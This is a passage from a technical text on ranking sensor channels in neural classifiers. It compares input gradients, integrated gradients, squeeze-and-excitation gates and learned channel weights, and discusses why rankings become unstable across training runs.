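Small-scale slopes are not fully reliable for any choice of output. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000A) to the log-odds changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by up to 10. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examines, among other methods, SmoothGrad, which reduces such effects by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

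### Saturation and integrated gradients

The vanishing gradient of a confident probability is an example of saturation, where an output levels off and almost stops responding to small changes in the input. Suppose a classifier has a single channel x and outputs the probability F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−10x)). At x = 1 the gradient is only 0.0005, even though moving the reading from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99995.

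Integrated gradients include the slopes on the way to the reading. The method starts from a reference input x′, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual window x. The attribution to channel c at time t is

IG(c,t) = (x(c,t) − x′(c,t)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(c,t) dα.

With a baseline of 0, the single-channel example gives F(1) − F(0), or about 0.5. With several channels, the attributions add up to the output for the window minus the output for the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over perhaps 20 to 300 steps, so the method needs that many times the computation of a plain gradient.

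When the log-odds are linear in the readings, each sensor's integrated gradient is its weight times its reading's distance from the baseline. In the window A = 0.3, B = 0.9, T = +1, a baseline of zero gives 3, −7.2 and 2.2, so the vibration reference has the largest effect. Averaging the absolute values over all windows gives about 11.7 for the accelerometer, 7.1 for the vibration reference and 2.2 for temperature, the same order as before.

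The choice of baseline can change this order. Suppose the thermometer reads 20 °C in the cool room and 24 °C in the warm one. The temperature term is then 1.1 times the reading minus 24.2, which still equals −2.2 or 2.2. With a baseline of 0 °C, the attribution is 22 in the cool room and 26.4 in the warm one, so the average absolute attribution is 24.2 and temperature ranks far ahead of the accelerometer. With a baseline of 22 °C, the average is 2.2 again.

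*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same effect in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Adding a constant to all inputs and adjusting the network to compensate left the predictions and plain gradients unchanged, but it changed integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Many sensors have such an offset, such as gravity on the vertical axis of an accelerometer. Zero is nevertheless the usual baseline for time series, according to *TIMING*. A zero baseline is safer if the channels have been centred first, because zero is then each channel's average.

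Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) compare several baselines on real sensors in a wind tunnel in *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*. They mounted a wing section on a flexible beam and sawed into the beam in stages. A neural network used 37 pressure sensors on the wing to distinguish six conditions of the beam. Its average accuracy was 91.6% with the wing level with the wind and 89.2% at a tilt of 8 degrees.

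In one window shown in detail, a baseline of zero pressure gave the highest scores to sensors 14, 15 and 16, near the front edge of the wing, with sensor 14 first. When the baseline was each sensor's average for that window, the top three were sensors 13, 16 and 17, and the scores were much smaller. Front-edge sensors ranked highest with every baseline, but their exact order changed.

The scores change because each baseline removes a different part of the signal. If the baseline contains a sensor's average, the attribution covers only the sensor's fluctuations around that average. The small scores therefore suggested that fluctuations contributed little. Franz and colleagues checked this by altering the trained network's inputs. The network was still right 50% of the time for the level wing and 62% for the tilted one when it received only the averages, but it did no better than guessing when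 it received only the fluctuations.

This check supports their conclusion about averages and fluctuations, but it altered all the sensors at once, so it doesn't test the ranking of individual sensors. Franz and colleagues also suggest that sensors with scores near zero carry little information about the damage. The scores can't establish that, because the network may not use every sensor that carries such information.

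### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A score meant to describe a trained classifier should change when the classifier loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do this by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and comparing the resulting maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

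Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps whether the weights were trained or random. Its maps looked convincing because they traced the edges in the image, which doesn't require a trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found a similar drop. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, because the method multiplies by the input, which hadn't changed. Sensor rankings usually rely on absolute values, so a thermometer with a large offset could stay in first place whatever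 the weights are.

Applying the check to a sensor ranking means replacing the trained weights with random ones, recalculating the channel scores and comparing the new order with the original. Two random orders of three channels match one time in six, so a single set of random weights isn't enough.

Passing the randomisation check shows that a score depends on the weights, but not that it describes them correctly. A method that assigned random numbers to the channels would pass easily. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this for a common measure of similarity between maps, and argue that noisy gradients do well in the check partly for this reason. They also blurred parts of images and measured how well each method predicted the effect on the classifier. Guided Backpropagation did much better in this test than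 plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had done worse in the randomisation check.

Failing the check doesn't always mean that a score is wrong, either. If the lower layers of a network ignore an input, new weights in the upper layers can't make the output depend on it, so an accurate score must stay at zero. Similarly, if the accelerometer enters the network unscaled, in milli-g, its standard deviation is about 1,400, and the scaled gradient will rank it first with almost any random weights. This ranking is accurate, because normal variation in the accelerometer would affect such a network the most.

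The outcome of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the check on this task. The check is therefore more useful for finding scores that come entirely from the inputs or the network's architecture than for choosing between methods.

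### Finding informative channels among noise

Testing whether gradients find the right channels requires data in which those channels are known. *ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) built such data from one-second sound recordings with ten channels. One channel contained a spoken word, which the classifier had to identify from 35 possibilities. The other nine contained either random noise or animal sounds from a rainforest.

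They added up the absolute attributions in each channel and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it singled out the speech channel. A method that couldn't tell the channels apart would score about 0.1. These are the results with animal sounds, where "ablation" means replacing inputs with zeros and measuring how the output changes:

| Network | Accuracy | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
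|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 63% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network with memory cells) | 76% | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 83% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 26% | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

With random noise in the other channels, the gradient scored between 0.46 and 0.68 and integrated gradients between 0.14 and 0.28. Shi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may have done worse because of the zero baseline, or because the straight path from it passes through unrealistic inputs. The gradient was also the most accurate method in a separate test on artificial formulas with 100 irrelevant features, repeated with five random seeds. They conclude that the gradient alone is enough to select features.

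Shi and colleagues' other experiments are less clear-cut. On images with an object in a fixed position, ablation often located the object better than the gradient did, sometimes by a wide margin. With one large vision Transformer and random background noise, ablation scored 0.71 and the gradient 0.20. They also used the methods to select from 369 features in a bank's customer data. They report that ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method, consistently beat older selection techniques, but they don't say this of the plain gradient.

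The sound test is also easier than most sensor rankings. Nine of its ten channels were useless, whereas all three in the running example help the classifier. The speech channel was informative on its own, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so the test contains nothing like the vibration reference. They also scaled every channel to the same range, which removes the problem of units. The results are good evidence that gradients can separate a useful channel from independent noise, but weak evidence that they can correctly rank several useful, overlapping channels.

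More recent tests on sensor recordings mostly concern moments in time rather than channels. *GRAIL* (2026) compares integrated gradients and other methods on heart recordings in which cardiologists marked the parts of each heartbeat, and on industrial sensor data without such markings. *TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the highest-scoring time points, sets the rest to zero and retrains the classifier. Because the classifier is retrained, this test measures how relevant the selected points are, not how much the original classifier relied on them.

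*TRACE-TS* (2026) scores channels by averaging integrated gradients for each sensor channel and activity in a smartphone dataset. It finds that these averages look similar to the attention weights of a language model that reads the same sensors. But the classifier's attributions were also training targets for that system, so some similarity was expected. The comparison doesn't show whether the classifier would fail without the highest-scoring channels.

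## Ranking sensors by squeeze-and-excitation weights

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) gates exist only if the designer built an SE block into the network before training, whereas input gradients can be calculated for any existing neural network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced the block in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* to make image classifiers more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it lowered the error rate of a standard network from 23.3% to 22.3%. They mention only in their conclusion that the gates might also serve as importance values, for example when deciding which parts of a network to delete.

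For sensor data, the block first averages each channel over the K time steps of a window:

z_c = (1/K) Σ x(c,t).

Two small layers then turn the averages into gates:

s = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂).

Here z is the list of averages, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Finally, the block multiplies every reading of channel c by that channel's gate, s_c.

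The first layer has fewer units than there are channels. Image networks usually use a sixteenth as many, which is too few for most sensor systems. *EEGDecoder-x*, which detects Alzheimer's and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease from 19 scalp electrodes, uses about a quarter as many units as channels.

In the running example, suppose the first layer has a single unit that calculates ReLU(A + B), the second layer multiplies the result by 1, −1 and 0 for the three channels, and there are no biases. In the window A = 0.3, B = 0.9, T = +1, the unit's value is 1.2. The gates are σ(1.2) = 0.77 for the accelerometer, σ(−1.2) = 0.23 for the vibration reference and σ(0) = 0.50 for temperature. If B were −0.9, A + B would be negative and the unit's value would be 0. All three gates would then be 0.50, so the accelerometer's gate would change even though its own reading stayed the same.

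Gates therefore differ from window to window, so a ranking has to average them over many windows. Hu and colleagues found that gates in the early layers of their network were similar across all kinds of images, while many later gates depended on the class and varied between images of the same class. In one late block, most gates were close to 1. A gate near 1 leaves its channel almost unchanged, so it doesn't show that the channel is vital, and Hu and colleagues concluded that this block mattered less than earlier ones.

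### Which channel a gate belongs to

An ordinary convolutional layer computes each output, called a feature map, by adding up filtered versions of all its input channels. A gate after such a layer therefore scales a mixture of sensors. If a feature map is 10A − 8B, where A and B are sensor signals, and its gate is 0.9, we can't tell from the gate how much of the credit belongs to A.

"Channel" can mean either a sensor stream or a feature map, so it is easy to overlook which of the two an SE block weights. *TFANet*, which decodes imagined movements, includes an SE block because some electrodes are more relevant to a movement than others. But the block averages over all electrodes and over time, so it produces one gate for each of 16 feature maps and none for individual electrodes.

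A gate corresponds to a single sensor only if the block acts on the input itself or follows layers that keep the channels separate, such as a depthwise convolution, which applies separate filters to each channel. *EEGDecoder-x* has one block on the electrodes and another on the feature maps, and only the first can rank electrodes. The data must also have no path around the block. The residual networks of Hu and colleagues add an ungated copy of the input back after the block. If the sensor inputs were gated this way, even a gate of 0 wouldn't remove the sensor.

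Adding an SE block to get a ranking also means training a new network, which may differ from the original in accuracy and in the sensors it relies on. If the classifier on the device has no SE block, the gates from a second network are at best indirect evidence of which sensors that classifier uses.

### One classifier with opposite rankings

Suppose the gates are the same in every window. The next layer multiplies each gated reading by a weight, so only the product of gate and weight affects the output. Here are two networks for the running example:

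| Channel | Gate in network 1 | Weight in network 1 | Gate in network 2 | Weight in network 2 | Product in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (A) | 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Vibration reference (B) | 0.8 | −10 | 0.4 | −20 | −8 |
| Temperature (T) | 0.2 | 11 | 0.9 | 2.44 | 2.2 |

Apart from rounding, both networks calculate 10A − 8B + 2.2T, so they give the same output for every input. The gates rank the accelerometer first and temperature last in network 1, and the other way round in network 2. A test that uses only the networks' outputs therefore can't show which ranking is better.

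Gates that vary between windows still leave some freedom, though less. For small gates, σ(u) is close to exp(u), so lowering a channel's bias by 0.69 roughly halves all its gates, and doubling the channel's weight in the next layer compensates.

Training may still favour some gates over others, because many training programs add a penalty on squared weights. If the products are fixed at 10, −8 and 2.2 and the penalty covers both the weights and the numbers that enter the sigmoid, the gates that minimise the penalty are about 0.97, 0.96 and 0.81. They rank the sensors in the same order as the absolute values of the products. But this ranking depends on units, as the unscaled input gradient does. With acceleration in milli-g, the accelerometer's product is 0.01 and the gate that minimises its penalty is 0.50, so it drops to last place. If the penalty leaves out the biases, they can set constant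 gates without adding to the penalty, so all three gates move towards 1 and there is no ranking.

One remedy is to put the channels on a common scale and rank them by the product of gate and weight. This still misses a channel's effect on the gates of other channels, since every gate is computed from the averages of all channels. For example, temperature could have a gate of 0.01 while the accelerometer's gate is 0.9 in the warm room and 0.1 in the cool one. With a weight of 10, an accelerometer reading of 1 would then contribute 9 in the warm room and 1 in the cool one, so the classifier would rely heavily on temperature despite its tiny gate.

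The input gradient includes both routes. With one reading per window and next-layer weights w, it is

∂F/∂x_c = w_c s_c + Σ w_j x_j ∂s_j/∂x_c,

where the sum runs over all channels j. The first term is the product of weight and gate, and the second is the effect through the gates. Someone who has a network with an SE block can calculate this gradient as easily as read off the gates.

### Signals that average to zero

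The squeeze-and-excitation block computes its gates from each channel's average. When the block follows a ReLU layer, its inputs can't be negative, so a high average means that a feature is strongly present. But a raw vibration signal, like the gyroscope signal from a swinging arm, averages to about zero whether it is strong or weak.

If all channels average to zero, z = 0. Without biases, both layers then output 0 and every gate is σ(0) = 0.5, whatever the network has learned. Suppose the vibration reference gave 500 independent readings per window. The readings have a standard deviation of 1.12, so their average would typically be within about 0.05 of zero. If the two layers together left this average unchanged, typical gates would lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

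Squeeze-and-excitation blocks often have no biases. Hu and colleagues removed the biases from the block's two layers in some of their experiments because this worked better on images. The formula in *EEGDecoder-x* also has no biases, so its electrode gates would all be near 0.5 for recordings that average to about zero in each window. Standardising each channel within each window sets every average to exactly zero, so without biases the gates would all be 0.5 for any type of sensor.

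Biases let the gates settle at other values. But if the averages are always close to zero, the gates hardly vary between windows, and the next layer's weights can compensate for them, as in the table above. If only some channels have averages that differ from zero, those channels control all the gates. In a suit with vibration sensors and one thermometer, the temperature reading could set the gates of every vibration sensor.

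A squeeze-and-excitation block for vibration data should use a summary that reflects the signal's strength, such as its variance or mean absolute value. Changing the summary can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. When Hu and colleagues used the maximum instead of the average, the error rate on images rose only from 22.3% to 22.6%. A different summary doesn't resolve the ambiguity between gates and weights, however.

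### How learned weights compare with other scores

The ambiguity shows that gates can be misleading, but not how often they are in practice. Ye, He and colleagues (2021) compared gates with a gradient-based score in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*. They trained an image classifier with SE blocks and recorded the gates of its feature maps for 10,000 test images. They then calculated the importance of the same feature maps with FullGrad and a smoothed version of it. FullGrad adds the contributions of the network's biases to those of the input gradient.

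For most images, Kendall's tau between the gates and the importance scores was only about 0.05. If there are no ties, the two scores put about 52.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The cosine similarity, another measure of agreement, was above 0.7, but it can be high just because all the gates are positive.

If gates don't pick out important features, it is less clear why they improve accuracy. To investigate, Ye and colleagues added the gates to the feature maps instead of multiplying by them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy was 79.6% without the block, 80.4% with it and 79.7% when the gates were added. They conclude that multiplication helps by making the network's output smoother near real images. The differences are small, but they show that better accuracy with a block is weak evidence that its gates measure importance.

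The comparison is limited as evidence about sensor rankings because the gates applied to hidden feature maps, not inputs, and FullGrad only estimates importance. Ye and colleagues didn't remove feature maps to test whether the gate values or the FullGrad scores were more accurate.

In *Optimal Use of Multi-spectral Satellite Data with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Vaze, Foley and colleagues (2020) put the SE block directly on the input of networks trained to outline vineyards in satellite images. The images had 12 bands, each recording a different range of wavelengths. They trained the networks on one vineyard in Australia, tested them on another, and scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is 100% when the predicted and true areas match exactly. Over ten random seeds per method, the average score was 84.68% with the SE block and 84.72% without it, a negligible difference given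 standard deviations of about 1.8 points.

Vaze and colleagues explain that the filters in the network's first layer can already emphasise or ignore bands, so the gates have little to add. For the same reason, the gates and the first layer's weights can compensate for each other. The paper doesn't report a test of the gate ranking by removing bands. Four bands chosen by an expert reached 81.15%, which was worse than using all 12, while an automatic search over combinations reached 86.53%. The 86.53% is probably too high because it is an average over the ten best models from a search guided by test results. Still, some bands may be worth dropping, and it would be useful to know whether their gates were low.

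*BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) compares learned weights with the effect of removing inputs. Its network estimates a person's risk of cognitive decline from heart, brain, activity and speech measurements. It uses self-attention instead of an SE block. Self-attention also learns weights that depend on the input, but in this network the four modalities' weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be 0.25 each.

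A simulation study generated data for 360 people at a time under seven sets of assumptions. It removed each modality by setting its features to their training averages, then measured the loss in AUC, the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition higher than a random person without it. The average attention weights all lay between 0.249 and 0.251, although removing some modalities lowered AUC by up to 0.041 and removing others did not lower it at all. Rank correlations between the weights and the removal effects ranged from −0.32 to +0.32, with an average of 0.07. In one simulation, speech carried no information but had an average weight of 0.250.

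Part of the reason is that BioSync has a second branch that bypasses the attention layer, so a modality with a low weight can still affect the result. In another simulation, heart and brain signals helped mainly in combination, which the second branch can't use because it is linear. The correlations were higher there, at 0.40 with 360 people and 0.70 with 1,440. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues also changed the training so that the weights varied more between people, but this didn't improve AUC.

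These results don't carry over directly to SE gates, which don't have to add up to a fixed total and may have no bypass. A rank correlation over only four modalities is also coarse. But the study shows that a network can learn to use its inputs very unequally while giving them almost identical weights.

### Training the gates to separate the sensors

Some methods change the training to make the weights more useful for ranking sensors. The most thorough attempt for sensor data is *CAFO*, by Kim, Hahn and colleagues (2024). It turns each channel into an image that marks which pairs of moments have similar readings, applies separate filters to each image, and calculates a gate from the average and maximum of the results. The marks can't be negative, so a vibration signal doesn't average out to zero. Each gate depends only on its own channel, so no channel can affect the classifier through another's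 gate.

Kim and colleagues noticed that the gates of different sensors overlapped so much that their order was unclear. They therefore added a penalty. For each sensor, they average the gate over the windows of each class, which gives the sensor a profile with one number per class. They put the profiles into a table Ā, with classes as rows and sensors as columns, and factor it as Ā = QR. The columns of Q are at right angles to one another, and the entries of R above its diagonal measure how much the sensors' profiles overlap. The training loss is

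L = L_CE + λ Σ |R_ij|, with the sum over i < j,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gates are never negative, so two profiles can be at right angles only if, for every class, at least one of the two gates is zero. The penalty therefore separates even equally useful sensors. With two identical accelerometers, it favours closing the gate of one. A network can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its gates and enlarging the next layer's weights, so the ambiguity between gates and weights remains.

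Kim and colleagues tested the ranking by removing sensors and retraining the network. Their main dataset comes from smart insoles with 14 channels, worn by 72 people during seven activities. An earlier system had reached 95% accuracy with all 14 channels. Their network reached 94% with the three highest-ranked channels and 71% with the three lowest-ranked. Because they retrained the network, these results are evidence of how relevant the channels are to the task, not of how much the original network relied on them, but relevance is what matters to someone designing a cheaper insole.

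They also removed channels one by one, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. A good ranking gives a large area, because accuracy falls quickly when the top channels are removed first. On the insole data, gates trained without the penalty did worse than plain input gradients in all four networks tested. With the penalty, they did better in three of the four. On a second dataset, from armbands with six channels, they did better in two of the four.

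The penalty was meant to make the rankings steadier too. Kim and colleagues trained each network five times on different parts of the data and compared the resulting rankings. These are the average values of Kendall's tau:

| Network | Insole: gates | Insole: gates with penalty | Insole: gradient | Armband: gates | Armband: gates with penalty | Armband: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
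| ResNet | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Without the penalty, the armband rankings agreed no better than chance. The penalty made rankings more consistent in seven of the eight cases, sometimes by a lot, but it made the MLP-Mixer's rankings on the insole data less consistent. More consistent rankings weren't always better. For the MLP-Mixer on the armband data, rankings from the gates with the penalty were far more consistent than those from the gradients, but the gradient rankings gave a larger area in the removal test (0.32 compared with 0.28).

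The penalty can also affect the classifier's accuracy. ShuffleNet's accuracy on the armband data fell from 84.6% to 81.0% with the penalty, but most of the other differences were small, and in some cases accuracy was higher with the penalty.

Kim and colleagues also added artificial channels of noise and regular waves to the insole data. The gates of these channels started near 0.5 and fell to the bottom of the ranking during training. As in the sound test of Shi and colleagues, the added channels were useless, so the result is weak evidence about the order of the useful channels.

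### Choosing channels by their learned weights

Another approach is to design the network so that later layers can't compensate for a low weight. Leite and Xiao (2021) do this in *Optimal sensor channel selection for resource-efficient deep activity recognition*. Their network processes each channel separately and scales its features to mean 0 and variance 1. It then adds up the features of all channels, using learned weights that sum to 1. Later layers receive only the total, so they can't rescale individual channels to undo the ranking.

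During training, the network randomly loses about a third of its channels at a time, so it learns to work with many combinations of them. An extra loss term favours uneven weights. After every 50 passes through the training data, the program adds channels in order of their learned values and measures the F1-score. It permanently drops any channel that raises the score by less than 0.005, so the final choice depends on both the learned values and the F1-score.

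On PAMAP2, the method kept 5 of 19 channels and reached an F1-score of 0.884, compared with 0.916 for a much larger network that used all of them. On Opportunity, it kept 4 of 29 and scored 0.864, compared with 0.898 for the larger network. The channels it dropped from PAMAP2 included the orientation readings, which the dataset's documentation describes as invalid, and the temperature readings that other researchers had left out by judgement. When Leite and Xiao trained without random channel loss, the score on PAMAP2 fell to 0.757, so how useful the ranking is depends on how the network was trained.

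These results show that the method finds small sets of channels that work well. They are weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the channels, because the competing selection methods used different classifiers and the paper doesn't test other sets of the same size in its own network.

The averaging problem also affects brain recordings. *A learnable EEG channel selection method for MI-BCI using efficient channel attention* (Tong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) ranks 22 scalp electrodes separately for each of nine people, using a network that has to distinguish four imagined movements. The network calculates the gates from each electrode's average with a single layer, which includes biases, instead of the SE block's two. But a filter has already removed everything slower than one cycle per second from the signals, so their averages over four seconds should be close to zero. The gates must then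 depend almost entirely on the biases, so they are nearly constant and the next layer can compensate for them.

The selected electrodes were still useful. Average accuracy was 75.8% with all 22 electrodes and 69.5% with each person's top eight, compared with 25% for guessing. Eight electrodes chosen with an SE-based layer gave 66.4%. As expected, most people's top eight were concentrated near the part of the brain that controls movement. However, Tong and colleagues compared their choice only with those of other learned selectors and used one fixed seed. It is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed without results for eight random electrodes or for the eight with the lowest gates. Neighbouring electrodes record similar signals, so many sets of eight might do nearly as well.

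Sometimes the only check on a sensor ranking is whether it matches anatomy. *A Novel Fabric Strain Sensor Array with Hybrid Deep Learning* (Chen, Chen and Wang, 2025) describes a knee band with eight stretch sensors in four rows of two. Ten men wore it while walking, standing and raising a leg from a seated position, and the classifier was 95% accurate. Sensors 2, 4 and 6 had the highest average channel weights. The paper attributes this to the upper three rows lying directly on the knee, and suggests keeping the sensors with high weights when resources are limited.

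The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why sensors 2, 4 and 6 each scored higher than the other sensor in their row. The paper reports no test in which sensors were removed, so the lower-scoring sensors might carry almost the same information, or the next layer might give them larger weights, offsetting their lower gates.

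## Repeating the rankings across training runs and architectures

Suppose the running example has a second accelerometer, A′, whose readings always match those of the first, A. A classifier can then split the weight of 10 between them in any way without changing its predictions. Their gradient scores are equal with 5A + 5A′, but A's score is nine times as large as that of A′ with 9A + A′.

When such a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent, the random seed determines how the weight is divided between the two accelerometers. Their readings are the same, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value. For example, weights that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end at 5.1 and 4.9. Another seed could give A′ the larger weight.

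The duplicate also changes the other channels' ranks. With two accelerometers, each has a gradient score of about 5 instead of 10, so the vibration reference, which scores 8, moves into first place even though the classifier depends on the acceleration signal as much as before.

Real sensors are never identical, but nearly identical ones cause almost the same problem. If each accelerometer has its own small error with variance 0.01, the best rule that ignores temperature is right 98.6% of the time when it weights the accelerometers equally and 98.5% when it uses only one. Detecting that difference would take well over 10,000 test windows. For this reason, *Assessing the value of integrating national longitudinal shopping data*, a paper on forecasting respiratory disease, warns that importance scores from one arbitrary model can be misleading.

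### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose expected loss is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher and colleagues look for the lowest and highest model reliance within this set and call the range "model class reliance":

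[min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f with expected loss ≤ expected loss of the reference + ε.

MR(f) is model f's reliance on the channel, with 1 meaning none.

With the error rate as the loss, the best rule of the form 10A − 8B + cT in the running example has c = 2.2 and an error rate of 0.7%. The error rate rises to 1.3% at both c = 0 and c = 4.8, so a tolerance of 0.6 percentage points includes every rule with c between those values. Scrambling temperature has no effect on the rule with c = 0 but raises the error rate of the rule with c = 4.8 to 6.1%, so reliance on temperature ranges from 1 to about 4.9 among rules of nearly equal accuracy. Varying the other weights too could widen this range.

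Every accurate model in the class relies on the channel if the lower end of the range is well above 1, and none does if the upper end is close to 1. These limits can be informative even about a model that outsiders can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues applied this reasoning to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors, assuming that their class contained an accurate model that relied on these factors as much as COMPAS does.

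They give procedures for computing the range for linear and kernel models, but describe doing so for neural networks as an open problem. Training a network repeatedly is a practical substitute, but it usually underestimates the range because training reaches only part of the Rashomon set. With small starting weights, for example, no seed would lead to 1,010A − 1,000A′, although this rule predicts just as well as 5A + 5A′.

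### Why a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem of duplicate sensors into a theorem. They define three properties that people might want from a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model's score for one feature is higher than for another, the ranking puts that feature above the other.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
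- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, there is a model f that gives j the higher score and a model f′ that gives k the higher score. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it also puts j above k for f′. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k above j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

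The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. A symmetry argument supports the assumption. Suppose exchanging two features changes nothing about how they relate to each other, to the remaining features or to the label. If a model gives the two features unequal scores, swapping its two inputs produces a new model with the same expected loss but with the scores exchanged.

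Correlated sensors don't necessarily have this symmetry. The accelerometer and the vibration reference in the example have a correlation of 0.63, but swapping them in the best classifier would reduce its accuracy from 99.3% to about 13%. The two sensors play different roles, so accurate classifiers don't differ in how they use them the way they do with two identical accelerometers.

The paper's data show the same distinction. In a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per sample, two measurements that had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons between training runs. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs kept their order. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to ranking two similar sensors worn side by side, but not necessarily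 to ranking a chest sensor against an ankle sensor with correlated readings.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the rest. By this definition, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, as were 93% of those with 20 or more features. A dataset with hundreds of pairs needs only one unstable pair to count, so these figures don't mean that most of each ranking was unreliable.

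Caraker and colleagues' experiment on the breast cancer data gives a better idea of how much of a ranking changes. They trained 50 models on the same data, varying only the seed, and scored them all on the same test set. Of the 435 pairs of features, 102 (23%) were unstable. When each run had its own split into training and test data, the number rose to 162 (37%). They attribute the increase to the changing test sets, but a new split also changes the training data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

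Another experiment on this dataset varied only the training data, and 45 pairs were unstable. Varying only the seed in that set-up gave 67 unstable pairs instead of 102, so the exact percentages depend on details of the training.

The random seed affects the ranking only if training uses random numbers. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 models gave identical rankings. New training data could still change the ranking, so this agreement is not evidence that it is reliable.

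Most of their experiments use boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. They also tested 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, where 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) were unstable. Because SHAP estimates for neural networks contain random error, they then scored a single network 20 times. Only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable in that test, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

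The dataset has only 569 samples, so these percentages may be higher than they would be for a large sensor dataset. None of the experiments uses input gradients or SE gates on raw sensor windows, but the theorem applies to any score. Kim and colleagues' armband rankings agreed no better than chance across five training runs, so sensor rankings can be at least as unstable.

In an experiment with simulated time series, Caraker and colleagues derived 30 features from five signals, for instance by averaging over a moving window, as people might when summarising windows before classifying them. Among pairs of features derived from the same signal, 27% were unstable. The least stable pair was a signal and its own five-step moving average, with a correlation of 0.996. Summing the scores of all features from each sensor removes this kind of instability from a sensor ranking, because the sum doesn't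 depend on how the scores are divided among those features.

### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Since a ranking can't have all three properties, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving up completeness. They train M models with different seeds, average each feature's score across the models, and report a tie when two features' averages don't differ clearly. If the models are independent, the variance of an average is 1/M of the variance of a single score. In simulated data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%.

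To decide whether two averages differ, they calculate

Z = |D| / (s/√M),

where D is the mean difference between the two scores and s is the standard deviation of that difference across models. They report a tie if Z is below 1.96. With only five models, as in their first round of testing, the usual cut-off from the t-distribution would be 2.78.

The number of models needed depends on how large the true mean difference Δ is compared with its standard deviation σ. For a 5% risk of getting the order of the averages wrong, their formula is

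M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so a stable order requires about 120 models. With 25 models, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons.

A clear difference between averages doesn't mean that individual models agree. With 25 models and Z = 2, the mean difference is only 0.4 standard deviations. If the differences are roughly normal, about a third of the models have the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues' workflow would classify this pair as stable, which is right for the average but not for a classifier that someone picks from the 25 and installs on a device.

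A user also can't predict from the average how the installed classifier will respond when a sensor fails. If that classifier is 9A + A′ − 8B + 2.2T, losing A is much worse than losing A′, even though the two are tied on average.

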